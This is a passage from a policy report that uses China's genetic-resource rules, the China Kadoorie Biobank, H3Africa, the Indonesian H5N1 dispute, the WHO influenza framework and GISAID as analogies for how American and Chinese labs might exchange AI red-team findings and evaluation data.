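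The British and American case is the hardest to judge. In June 2026, US restrictions cut off access to Fable 5, whose safeguards British testers had helped examine. The two countries' institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 the following month. But the dispute over Fable 5 was between the US government and Anthropic, and there is no public sign of a dispute between the institutes.

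Researchers in the scientists' dialogues kept meeting and publishing joint statements after the US government restricted one of their hosts, but they exchanged nothing that either government needed to stop. The official talks have survived bigger disputes, over copied models and chips, but have so far produced only agreements on next steps.

The law doesn't explain why American and Chinese institutes haven't run even a simple joint test. The network's pilot used public questions and published weights, and the testers exchanged only settings and scores. Institutes in Boston and Beijing could normally exchange all of that without a licence if their universities and funders agreed. They could repeat the pilot with Gemma 4 and Kimi K3, then add newly written prompts in English and Mandarin.

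## How genomic research fared under national control of data

Geneticists have worked under national controls on research material for much longer than AI researchers have. China issued its first rules on human genetic resources in 1998. The term covers samples that contain human DNA, such as blood and tissue, and the genetic information obtained from them. Like the chats the Beijing laboratory wants to share, this material comes from large numbers of ordinary people, and a foreign partner can't easily replace it.

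### The sampling in Anhui

In the mid-1990s Xu Xiping, an epidemiologist at Harvard, led studies that collected blood from thousands of villagers in Anhui, a poor province in eastern China. Many families had lived in the same area for generations, which makes inherited disease easier to trace. Xu worked with Chinese institutions. His funders included the US government and Millennium Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to use the genes behind asthma, obesity and other conditions to develop drugs.

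Pomfret and Nelson reported in a Washington Post investigation, *An Isolated Region's Genetic Mother Lode* (2000), that some villagers had given blood in the hope of medical care they never got, and knew little about the research. A US government inquiry then found faults in how Harvard had reviewed and supervised the studies. Harvard's president, Lawrence Summers, said at Peking University in 2002 that Harvard had behaved badly. The US government closed the inquiry in 2003, after Harvard had changed its procedures.

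The villagers complained about consent and care, while Chinese scientists and officials objected that foreigners were taking something valuable out of the country. The geneticist Tan Jiazhen had warned China's leaders of this in a 1997 letter. The first rules followed in June 1998, two years before the Post's story, and dealt mainly with that objection.

That complaint persists. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) repeats a warning from the Ministry of State Security that foreign organisations have collected blood under the guise of tourism, research and medical testing. It also reports that in 2025 customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a smuggling ring that had sent more than 100,000 samples of pregnant women's blood abroad. The smuggling case is poor evidence against scientists, because in an earlier case of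 the same kind a court convicted someone who had sent pregnant women's blood to Hong Kong to learn the sex of the fetus, not for research.

### From the 1998 measures to the 2023 rules

The 1998 measures required approval for joint projects with foreigners and for sending samples abroad. The law firm Guantao points out that they focused on physical samples and had no procedure for giving genetic information to foreigners. That gap mattered more every year as sequencing became cheaper and laboratories could send genomes electronically instead of shipping blood samples.

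The State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2024) closed the gap. They first took effect in July 2019. The science ministry added detailed rules in July 2023, and a revision in March 2024 moved responsibility from the ministry to the National Health Commission.

Suppose a laboratory in London wants to sequence the genomes of 4,000 people in Chengdu to study a heart condition. Under the 2019 regulation and the 2023 rules, it would go through these steps:

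1. London needs a Chinese partner, such as a hospital, because foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China, or send it abroad.
2. The two partners apply together for approval. They submit a research plan, a consent form, ethics approvals and an agreement on how they will divide the benefits.
3. If any blood is to leave China, they need approval for that too, though they can ask for it in the same application.
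4. Before the hospital opens the genetic data to London, it reports the transfer and deposits a backup copy with the state. The National Health Commission tells applicants that they may share the data once they have a registration number.
5. Because the project would sequence more than 500 people, the data also needs a security review.

The hospital must separately follow the general rules on exporting personal data, since a genome is sensitive personal information.

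Article 24 of the regulation requires Chinese researchers to take a substantial part in the research from start to finish. The Chinese partner must also have full access to all records and data, and receive a backup. The partners must jointly apply for and own any resulting patent.

The patent clause is easier to get around than the other two. Morgan Lewis' *Strategic Compliance* (2026) advises drug companies to have the Chinese partner grant them an exclusive, worldwide and irrevocable license to its share of the patent, and suggests defining the jointly owned inventions as narrowly as possible. The Chinese partner would then still own its share but have little control over it. A foreign company would find it much harder to avoid sharing records, because the partner would notice if they didn't arrive.

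### The penalties announced in 2018

In October 2018 China's science ministry published penalties against six organisations. Citeline's *China Further Tightens Oversight Of Human Genetic Research* lists among them the drug company AstraZeneca, the contract research company WuXi AppTec and BGI, China's best-known sequencing company. The ministry had decided some of the cases years earlier.

The 2015 case is the most relevant to academic research. BGI and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai had worked with the University of Oxford on a study of depression in Chinese women without the necessary approval, and BGI had sent some of the genetic information abroad over the internet. The ministry ordered the two Chinese institutions to stop the study and destroy the samples and data that had not left China. This removed China's own copy but could not affect any data already abroad. The ministry also suspended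 the institutions' international work on genetic resources until they had corrected the violations.

WuXi AppTec's offence was to send 5,165 samples of human serum abroad labelled as dog plasma. Song and Liu (2025) recount in *Statistic tells* that AstraZeneca lost two permits because it had passed leftover samples from an approved project to other companies. They found eight penalties between 2015 and 2020, the last two for false application documents, and none from 2021 to 2024.

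Eight penalties in six years is few compared with the thousands of permits China issues each year. Publishing the penalties probably changed behavior more than imposing them did, because hospital lawyers could now see that an approved project might still be penalized over its leftover material.

### The 2026 revision

On 8 May 2026 the National Health Commission published a draft that would loosen the 2023 rules in several places.

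| Subject | 2023 rules | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting samples for a large population study | Approval needed above 3,000 people | Approval needed above 10,000 people |
| Which organisations count as foreign | Those that foreigners own, control or significantly influence | Those in which foreigners hold at least 50 per cent |
| Genetic data for a paper or conference | Report, deposit a backup and wait | Deposit the data with the national bioinformation centre first |
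| Sequence data on more than 500 people | Separate security review | No separate review mentioned |

The third change would matter most to academics. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that the existing report takes one or two weeks in practice, even for a conference talk. Under the draft, depositing the data would count as the report. The state would still get a copy, but officials could no longer delay a paper by being slow to issue a registration number.

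The draft would also let the partners exchange data within an approved project without filing a new report each time, if their agreement covers the exchange and their application named the foreign recipient. Genetic information that is already public would need no report. In a public health emergency, the commission would decide within five working days of receiving a complete application.

The 2023 rules had already excluded clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data, though Morgan Lewis lists that exclusion among the draft's relaxations.

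The commission issued the final rules on 11 November 2026, and they took effect the same day. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) confirms that they still ban foreign collection, require a Chinese partner, and require approval for joint research and for exporting samples. The official summary also mentions simpler procedures for sharing information and an emergency route. It doesn't give the new thresholds or the ownership test, and the final version has one more article than the draft, so a foreign laboratory should check Order No. 16 itself before relying on the right-hand column of the table.

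Even so, the trend is fairly clearly toward looser rules. The number of people a study could include before it needed approval to collect samples rose from 500 in 2019 to 3,000 in 2023, and the draft proposed raising it to 10,000. Regulators began by guarding almost everything, but came to think that much of it didn't need guarding. The Atlantic Council calls the result "managed openness", in which the state makes routine medical collaboration easier but keeps a veto over the genetic data it considers strategic. China's controls on AI technology are at a much earlier stage and may not loosen in the same way.

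### What the permit figures show

Song and Liu counted the permits that the Chinese government published.

| Year | All permits | International collaboration | Export of samples | Revoked or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,690 | 3,661 | 0 | 317 |
| 2022 | 6,900 | 4,729 | 1 | 309 |
| 2023 | 5,328 | 3,853 | 10 | 203 |
| 2024 | 2,214 | 1,871 | 10 | 236 |

Permits for international collaboration fell by 60 per cent in two years. Song and Liu think much of the fall is due to the 2023 rules, which took clinical and imaging data out of the permit system, merged overlapping applications, and let many drug trials go ahead after a filing. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that joint research collapsed. They also note that collaboration permits rose from 72 per cent of all permits in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2024. This is weak evidence that joint research is healthy, because the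 share rose largely through a steep drop in permits for collecting samples, many of which applicants no longer needed.

The export column is also misleading. It shows ten permits for 2024, but samples probably left China on other occasions too, because partners can include an export plan in their application for a joint project.

The figures mostly describe the drug industry. Every sponsor that took part in at least 1 per cent of the projects in 2023 and 2024 was a company, such as BeiGene, AstraZeneca or Roche. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug in China has to test it there and can afford lawyers. A university geneticist can switch to studying genomes from another country, and these figures would not include researchers who did so.

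Delay is harder to measure than the number of permits. The May 2026 draft gives officials 20 working days to decide on a permit and lets them add 10 more, but time spent on expert assessment doesn't count toward the limit. A genome is just as useful after a six-week wait, so delay does much less harm to genomic research than it would to research on a batch of jailbreaks.

A fall in joint papers could also come from causes other than China's 2019 regulation, because the pandemic and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigations into foreign ties arrived within about two years of it. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, found that after the investigations began in 2018, the productivity of American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China fell relative to that of those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

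Tight control did not always stop publication. When scientists published a map of genetic variation across Chinese populations in *Nature* in 2023, some Chinese scholars argued that releasing the data could threaten national security. Song and Liu report that the authorities had approved the release.

### Three European funders stop

The clearest damage came from a more general law, China's Data Security Law, which took effect in 2021. In April 2025, Reuters' *China's data protection rules prompt pause from major European research funders* revealed that the German Research Foundation, the Swedish Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation had offered no new joint funding with China's main science funder since that year, a pause nobody had announced.

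The funders worried most about the category of important data. The Swiss said its definition was unclear, so their researchers could not tell when a project might bring penalties. The Germans thought exporting anything in the category would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Their last round of projects with the Chinese funder had covered subjects such as the airborne spread of antibiotic resistance and the virus that causes COVID-19. The three funders had contributed a total of about $17 million to that round.

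By then China had narrowed the problem with its March 2024 provisions, but the funders had still not returned a year later. A European official told Reuters that China's science ministry did not see why governments needed to clarify the matter and had recommended that researchers sort it out themselves. Researchers can't remove a funder's legal liability, so that advice was useless to the funders.

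Other European funders faced the same law and carried on, so the law alone can't explain the pause. On the day Reuters published its story, NYU Shanghai's *2025 NSFC-RS, FWO, CNR, and BRFFR Joint Research Program* (2025) advertised a joint call between the same Chinese funder and Britain's Royal Society, the Flemish Research Foundation and Italy's National Research Council. How much legal risk an institution will accept seems to matter nearly as much as the law itself.

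Caixin's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026) reports that the European Union has since added its own restrictions, excluding Chinese institutions from biotechnology, AI and other core areas of Horizon Europe, its €95.5 billion research programme.

The United States tried to address the problem in the science agreement it reached with China in December 2024. The text, which Reuters obtained, calls for a full and timely exchange of data from joint activities. If either country triggers the dispute procedure, the two must meet within 60 days to discuss their differences over access to data. The three European funders had no publicly known equivalent.

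### The United States closes its genetic databases

On 4 April 2025, less than four months after that agreement, the NIH closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China and the other countries of concern. These databases hold genetic and health records from studies that American taxpayers paid for. Researchers had to apply for access and promise to protect participants' privacy. Researchers in China whose projects were already under way lost access too.

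The ban probably did not break the agreement, because the agreement covers joint activities and a Chinese laboratory using an American database was often working alone. American officials also complained that Chinese institutions could use American genetic data while China limited access to its own, a complaint much like China's in the 1990s.

Under China's system, the London laboratory can find a Chinese partner, file the forms and usually get an answer. The NIH ban depends on where an institution is, so a university in Shanghai can't gain access by accepting stricter conditions. The NIH's fully public databases, such as GenBank, stayed open, so the ban affects research that needs individual patients' records. A Chinese team that wants to check an American finding about a rare cancer, for example, may no longer be able to see the data behind it.

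### The China Kadoorie Biobank

Between 2004 and 2008, researchers from Oxford and China recruited about 512,000 adults in ten areas of China, five urban and five rural. They asked participants about diet, smoking and illness, took measurements and blood samples, and have since followed their health through death registers and health insurance records. The study is named after the Kadoorie Charitable Foundation, a Hong Kong charity that paid for the early work. British funders and the Chinese government have also contributed.

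Oxford and its Chinese partners, now led by Peking University, run the biobank together from coordinating centres in Oxford and Beijing. Chinese staff recruited the participants and carry out the follow-up. BGI genotyped the DNA of about 100,000 participants in Shenzhen, according to *Genotyping and population characteristics of the China Kadoorie Biobank* (2023), by Walters, Millwood and colleagues.

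Researchers elsewhere can apply for much of the biobank's information about lifestyle and disease, but the biobank says that China's regulations limit the sharing of genetic data. Outsiders therefore generally have to work with the biobank's own researchers to use the genetic data, though the partners do publish summary results.

Both countries got things they could not easily have produced alone. British scientists gained a study population with diseases, habits and genes that are uncommon in Britain. Many East Asians, for instance, carry gene variants that make alcohol unpleasant to drink. In 2019 the partners compared people with and without these variants and found that moderate drinking does not protect against stroke, although earlier studies had suggested that it does. Britain has too few carriers for such a study. China got one of the world's largest health studies, experience in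 running it, joint authorship, and evidence about its own population, including a forecast that smoking would eventually kill about half of the young men who started and did not stop.

The biobank satisfies most of what Article 24 requires, but not because of the article, since the study began 15 years before the regulation. The biobank is better evidence that a partnership in which both sides do real work can adapt to such a rule when it is introduced.

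The biobank also narrowly passes the test for reciprocity. Both sides have contributed for more than twenty years, and the data and papers have appeared. The closest thing to a serious dispute was the penalty over the depression study, which involved the same British university and the same Chinese sequencing company. The biobank continued after the penalty and later under the 2019 regulation, with tighter terms for outsiders. The partners have not publicly broken with each other.

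### H3Africa and the Sanger Institute

African scientists had long complained of "helicopter research", in which foreigners fly in, collect samples and publish the results at home. Human Heredity and Health in Africa, or H3Africa, was a ten-year programme meant to avoid this. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, put about $176 million into it before it ended in 2022.

The money went directly to African institutions, whose scientists led the projects. The programme paid for sample stores in Uganda, Nigeria and South Africa, and for a network that trained Africans to analyse genetic data, so that a lack of local expertise would not force samples abroad. Researchers had to share their data eventually, but outsiders could not publish on it until about two years after the researchers produced it. The programme expected foreigners who asked for samples to involve African collaborators.

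Delaying the release of data was a compromise. Genomics funders usually want data released quickly, but a well-equipped laboratory in Boston could analyse a new dataset faster than the team in Kampala that had spent three years collecting it. The delay gave the Kampala team time to publish first. Everyone else, including African scientists outside the project, had to wait up to two years for the data.

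A 2020 study in *Nature* of 426 people from 50 African ethnolinguistic groups found more than three million previously undescribed genetic variants. African scientists led the work, and the data went into an archive where others could apply to use it.

Sharing genetic samples across borders without clear terms can end in dispute, as it did in Britain. In *Major U.K. genetics lab accused of misusing African DNA* (2019), Stokstad reported in *Science* that whistleblowers had accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, near Cambridge, of planning to commercialise a chip for reading genetic variants. The institute had designed the chip with DNA from African participants, obtained through separate agreements with African institutions. Stellenbosch University in South Africa objected that nobody had agreed to commercial use and demanded the return of its samples, some of which came from the Nama, an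 indigenous people. Sanger denied wrongdoing and said that it had not commercialised the chip.

Even by Sanger's account, the partners understood the agreements differently, and they discovered this only after the DNA was in Britain. Stellenbosch could ask for the samples back, but it could do little about what Sanger had already learned from them. The laboratory in Beijing would be in the same position if Boston trained a commercial model on the Beijing laboratory's test prompts.

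### Which terms did the work

| Arrangement | Reciprocal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's sampling in Anhui | No | Villagers disputed that they had received the promised care |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | Yes, narrowly | Both sides kept contributing and received data and papers, through a penalty on a related project and tighter rules |
| Three European funders and China's | No | The funders stopped in 2021 and had not resumed by 2025 |
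| Chinese use of NIH databases | No | Nobody had promised a return, and the NIH ended access |
| H3Africa | Not fully tested | Both sides delivered, but the programme had no serious dispute of its own |
| Sanger and Stellenbosch | No | Stellenbosch demanded its samples back |

H3Africa could arguably be rated higher, because Wellcome is Sanger's main funder as well as one of H3Africa's, and the programme continued for three years after the accusations. But Sanger did not run H3Africa, and the programme's African scientists had no reason to give up their own grants over the accusations.

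In both of the more successful cases, scientists in the country that supplied the samples did much of the research. They knew what the data contained, were named as authors on the papers, and kept skills and equipment afterwards. A foreign partner that wanted next year's data had to keep working with them. Article 24 supports this arrangement by requiring full access to records, so neither partner has to wonder whether the other is hiding something. Researchers from Boston and Beijing would have the same protection if they ran each test together and both kept the logs.

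H3Africa gave its researchers a head start to address a narrower fear, that a richer laboratory would publish first. A similar head start could suit an evaluation dataset that took a year to build, but not jailbreaks.

Agreeing in advance on who may use the material, and for what, also seems to matter. The May 2026 draft would let partners exchange data repeatedly within an approved project if they had named the recipient at the start, and the Sanger dispute was about a use the partners had not agreed on. The term on joint patents has achieved the least. The biobank mainly produced data and papers, and companies already have a standard way to leave their Chinese partners with very little of a patent's value.

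Both projects also benefited from a decade or more of support from charities and public funders, which gave the partners enough time to collect data and publish from it.

The biobank has succeeded, but a geneticist in Boston who doubts one of its genetic findings generally can't get the individual records to repeat the analysis without working with the people who made the finding. An AI safety exchange on the same terms could work well for its two laboratories and still leave other researchers unable to check whether a model is as safe as the partners say.

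## How virus sharing was tied to vaccines and payments

Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network of laboratories that watch for new flu viruses. National laboratories test patients and send some of the samples to a few specialist laboratories, which identify new strains and prepare the viruses that manufacturers need to make vaccines. A flu sample therefore provides both a warning of a new strain and the raw material for a product. A red-team finding can similarly alert one developer to a risk and help another compete.

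### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending the network samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that Indonesia was reacting to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The WHO also acknowledged that some recipients of shared viruses had sought patents on modified versions without the supplying countries' consent.

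Indonesia argued that the system benefited rich countries at the expense of poor ones. Developing countries gave away their viruses for free, and companies in industrialised countries patented the vaccines they made from them and sold those vaccines at prices the developing countries could not afford. If a pandemic began in Indonesia, Indonesians might be the first to die and still be among the last to get a vaccine.

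Indonesia also claimed to own the samples, based on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives countries control over the genetic resources in their territory. Fidler doubts that the treaty applies, because countries negotiated it to conserve plants and animals, and Indonesia wanted to get rid of this virus. But no treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share the samples. The WHO's revised health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, require countries to provide "public health information", and governments disagreed about whether that includes virus samples.

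Several attempts to settle the dispute failed. In March 2007 the United States and Japan gave six countries, including Indonesia, a total of $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines, but Indonesia still wanted a lasting right to vaccines made from its samples. In May the WHO's member states asked the organization to build a vaccine stockpile and propose fairer rules. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, though the basic disagreement remained.

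Indonesia's complaint about vaccines was fair, but withholding virus samples was dangerous. The WHO's laboratories could no longer track the virus in one of the worst-affected countries, and without recent strains they could not keep tests and trial vaccines up to date. H5N1 did not start spreading easily between people during those months, so it is unknown how much harm the gap could have done.

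In 2009, before governments had agreed on new rules, a different flu virus, H1N1, spread from North America and caused a pandemic. Mexico shared its samples promptly, but rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine that manufacturers could make, so the WHO had to ask for donations. It eventually delivered about 78 million doses to 77 countries. The first doses arrived in January 2010, after infections had peaked in much of the world.

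### How the influenza framework works

In May 2011 the WHO's member states unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic and leaves out ordinary seasonal flu. Suppose a hospital in Jakarta finds a new bird flu virus in a patient:

1. Indonesia's national laboratory sends a sample to one of the WHO's specialist laboratories. Indonesia thereby agrees that the network may study the virus and pass it on under fixed terms.
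2. A standard contract covers every transfer within the network. The laboratories should not seek patents on the virus itself. They must credit the laboratory in Jakarta and try to involve its scientists in their research and papers.
3. A company outside the network has to sign a second contract, with the WHO, before it can receive the virus. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer chooses at least two of six commitments. It can, for example, donate 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as the doses are made, reserve 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The WHO may negotiate a share between 5 and 20 per cent.
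4. Manufacturers that use the network also make a yearly payment, whether or not there is a pandemic. Together they are supposed to cover half of the network's running costs, which works out at about $28 million a year.
5. The WHO spends most of this money on laboratories and other preparations, and sets some aside for responding to a pandemic.

The second contract addresses Indonesia's complaint by giving the WHO its share of the vaccine during production, rather than after manufacturers have filled rich countries' orders.

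The yearly payment is simpler to run than a royalty because manufacturers pay for using the network as a whole, so nobody has to prove that a particular vaccine came from a particular sample. AI developers could contribute money or computing time to a shared collection of red-team findings in the same way, without tracing which finding led to which fix.

### What the framework has delivered

By its fifteenth anniversary, the framework had collected $350 million and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That equals about twelve and a half years of full payments, so manufacturers have mostly paid what they owed. WHO had also signed more than 100 of the contracts for recipients outside the network, though some are with universities, which promise much less than manufacturers do.

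The contracts reserve about 11 per cent of future pandemic flu vaccine for the WHO. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, the WHO would receive 440 million, enough for 220 million people at two doses each. The WHO has also secured up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health. It does function in ordinary years, but its most important promise is untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011 and no manufacturer has yet had to hand over pandemic vaccine. The contracts bind companies, but a government could still stop a company from exporting. India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, which left an international programme for poorer countries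 short of doses it had ordered from an Indian manufacturer.

The WHO's anniversary figures cover money, contracts and products but not samples, and the record on sharing samples is mixed. In March 2013 China announced the first human cases of another bird flu, H7N9. It published the virus's genetic sequences the same day and sent samples to WHO laboratories abroad within about two weeks. But in August 2018 the New York Times reported that China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year, despite repeated requests.

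The framework did little to prevent this. It is a resolution rather than a treaty, so countries have made only a political commitment to share viruses, while manufacturers have binding contracts. A country may also choose which specialist laboratory receives its samples, and one of those laboratories is in Beijing.

Another gap in the framework, which grew as technology improved, is that its contracts cover physical viruses but not their genetic sequences. In 2013, scientists at the drug company Novartis and their partners used the published H7N9 sequence to begin making a vaccine virus before they received a sample. A company that can work from a sequence may never need to sign a contract for the sample. China's first rules on human genetic resources had the same gap.

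### GISAID's bargain over sequences

Many of those sequences are in GISAID, a database that scientists and officials set up in 2008, during the dispute over bird flu. Governments had several reasons to withhold sequences. *Data, disease and diplomacy* mentions the economic damage to a country identified as the source of an outbreak and the hope of profiting from new medicines. Scientists also feared that a better-equipped laboratory would publish first.

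GISAID offers credit, instead of vaccines or money, to those who share virus data. Access is free, but users must identify themselves and accept its terms. The terms require users to acknowledge the laboratories that collected and sequenced the samples, to try to collaborate with them, and not to pass the data to anyone who has not accepted the same terms. The laboratories keep their rights in the data.

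These terms attracted a huge amount of data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The first genome appeared on a different website, but Chinese laboratories released theirs through GISAID within days. By early 2021, GISAID held more than 700,000 genomes from over 160 countries, according to Science's *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* puts the number of viruses at more than 17 million.

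### The users GISAID cut off

Complaints increased as the database grew. *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration*, an article in Science, reports that a dozen scientists described unexplained interruptions, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters. One of them, Angie Hinrichs, who builds family trees of the virus, lost access to two convenient files and then had to download sequences 10,000 at a time, or about 70 downloads for the whole collection.

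A more serious dispute followed in March 2023 over the genetic data from the Wuhan market that China had held back for three years. A group of foreign scientists found some of the data on GISAID and analysed it. The data disappeared from public view after the scientists contacted the Chinese researchers who had submitted it. GISAID (2023) then temporarily suspended the scientists' access while it investigated complaints that they had broken its terms. A rule meant to protect laboratories from being scooped could also slow the study of how a pandemic began.

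On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped updating the file it had supplied since early 2020 to Nextstrain, a widely used website that shows how viruses are evolving. Bedford and Neher (2025) write in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that GISAID cited limited resources and said too few people were downloading a data package linked to the file. They replied that the file's main purpose was to update the website, which still had many visitors every day. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and send back the results, but Nextstrain declined because it changes its software continually and wants to keep its own analyses separate from other people's.

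GISAID has since explained why it ended four such feeds. It says one user shared login details, another kept drawing data for a website that was often out of date, and a third let anonymous visitors download the whole collection. It says it ended the fourth feed, evidently Nextstrain's, mainly because of low use. However, in answers that Nextstrain (2025) published, GISAID also accused Nextstrain of breaking the terms in earlier years. All four users kept their ordinary access.

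If GISAID's account is accurate, the third decision was reasonable, because a laboratory that shared data on condition that users identify themselves would have had good reason to complain. The decision on Nextstrain is harder to defend, because it made new variants harder to follow and the reason GISAID gave was a modest saving in effort. One user appealed, but a GISAID board rejected the appeal. An AI safety database run on similar terms would need an independent appeals process and should give users notice before cutting them off.

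### Open databases

The main alternative is a group of public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan, including GenBank. They copy data from one another, and anyone can download it anonymously. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) criticises them for having almost no governance and points out that a government could cut their funding or block access. Pathoplexus, a newer database, is designed to combine openness with some protection for the laboratories that submit data.

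| | GISAID | GenBank and its partners | Pathoplexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can download | Registered users who accept the terms | Anyone | Anyone |
| What users owe | Credit, an effort to collaborate, and no passing on of data | Nothing beyond normal scientific courtesy | For some data, permission before publishing, for up to a year |
| Main advantage | Data from many more countries | Little risk that one user loses access | Laboratories can publish first without hiding their data |
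| Main weakness | One organisation decides who keeps a data feed | Many countries send their data elsewhere | Still small |

Nextstrain still analyzes open data, but Bedford and Neher say this data covers fewer parts of the world because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Those countries could have used GenBank for free. Their choice is fairly good evidence that credit and control persuade some laboratories to share, though habit must explain part of it.

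### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The 2011 framework covered only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. The WHO's member states adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the details of sharing viruses and benefits to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

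The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models they discussed in July.

| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where viruses and data stay | With the countries or regions that supply them | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
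| What a company does first | Accepts the supplier's terms for access and signs a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO | Follows terms that vary with the type of access |
| Main aim | Control for the supplying country | Easy participation and fast research |

Both models include a network of laboratories under WHO coordination, binding contracts, and a permanent identifying number for each sample and its sequences. The dispute over contracts is mainly about when governments write them. In December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed complete standard contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries feared that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to get viruses elsewhere. Under one option, the annex would set only minimum requirements, and the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer later.

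Many countries in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean want standard contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU's chief negotiator had called this a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied, on behalf of the Group for Equity, an alliance that includes China, that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to. The United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025, when it announced it was leaving the WHO.

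Governments also disagree about when a country must give a warning. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that many countries, particularly developed ones, want others to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous virus. The EU worries that a country might otherwise conceal a virus on the grounds that it posed no active risk. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since a virus in a remote bat cave may not threaten anyone yet. One delegate from a developing country refused to accept any duty to share unless the benefits also began early in an outbreak. American and Chinese officials will face a similar choice when they decide which AI incidents require a warning.

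Some critics think access to viruses is the wrong thing to bargain with. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that it gives countries little leverage because companies can often get the same virus from another source. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes a case from 2016, when Brazil's benefit-sharing laws held up access to its Zika samples. Once the virus reached Puerto Rico, American government scientists could collect their own.

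Love would instead have governments require companies to provide benefits when they seek approval to sell a pandemic product. Regulators would not have to trace which virus a company had used, and scientists could share freely in the meantime. The plan's weakness is that companies care most about approval in the largest and richest markets, whose governments least need donated vaccine. The EU's AI Act uses market access in a similar way to get reports of serious incidents.

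The ninth round of talks opened on 2 November 2026 and produced no agreed text. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for finishing the annex. As of early December 2026, the agreement is not in force, and it will still need 60 ratifications once governments finish the annex.

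### Which arrangements were reciprocal

| Arrangement | Reciprocal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flu network before 2011 | No | It promised the countries that supplied viruses no share of the vaccine, and Indonesia stopped sending samples |
| Influenza framework | Partly | Manufacturers paid through at least one dispute over samples, but the vaccine promise is untested |
| GISAID, for ordinary users | Yes | Laboratories kept submitting and users kept giving credit through several disputes |
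| GISAID, for the users who lost data feeds | No | The exchange had not recovered by January 2026 |
| GenBank and its partners | No | Nobody promised a return |
| Pandemic agreement | No | It has not begun |

The assessment of GISAID is generous, because credit is easier to check than collaboration. A laboratory in Kampala, for example, can see whether a paper names it, but cannot easily tell whether the authors made a real effort to work with it.

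### Agreeing the return in advance

Bargaining during an emergency has a poor record. Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples brought few vaccines at the time and put everyone at greater risk. In 2009 the WHO asked for help after others had reserved the doses, and Brazil's samples lost their bargaining value while officials were still working out terms. The influenza framework has produced regular payments and contracts that are ready to use. Agreeing in advance on what countries receive for sharing viruses has clearly worked better for securing money. It would probably work better for vaccines too, though only a flu pandemic will show whether companies and their governments keep their promise to supply them.

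Countries also find it easier to accept an agreement as fair before an outbreak, when none of them knows whether it will have the virus or need the vaccine. Once an outbreak starts, the country with the first samples has an advantage that may last only weeks, so it is tempted to hold out for a high price, and other countries are tempted to wait.

But negotiating in advance can take years. The influenza framework took four years from the 2007 resolution, and the talks on the pandemic agreement and its annex have already taken longer. Governments that aren't facing an outbreak have time to argue over details, and the pandemic talks cover many more diseases and products than the influenza framework does.

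Speed matters even more for jailbreaks. If a batch of red-team findings loses half its value every 49 days, a nine-month pause, about as long as Indonesia's, would leave it with about 2 per cent of its original value. That is another reason for the laboratories in Boston and Beijing to agree their terms in advance. They could follow the influenza framework and, as far as Chinese law allows, start with a narrow subject, such as flaws that let a model carry out cyberattacks. Each laboratory could give the other regular access to computers or test data, even in months when it received no findings.

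## How benefit-sharing worked for plants, seeds and genetic sequences

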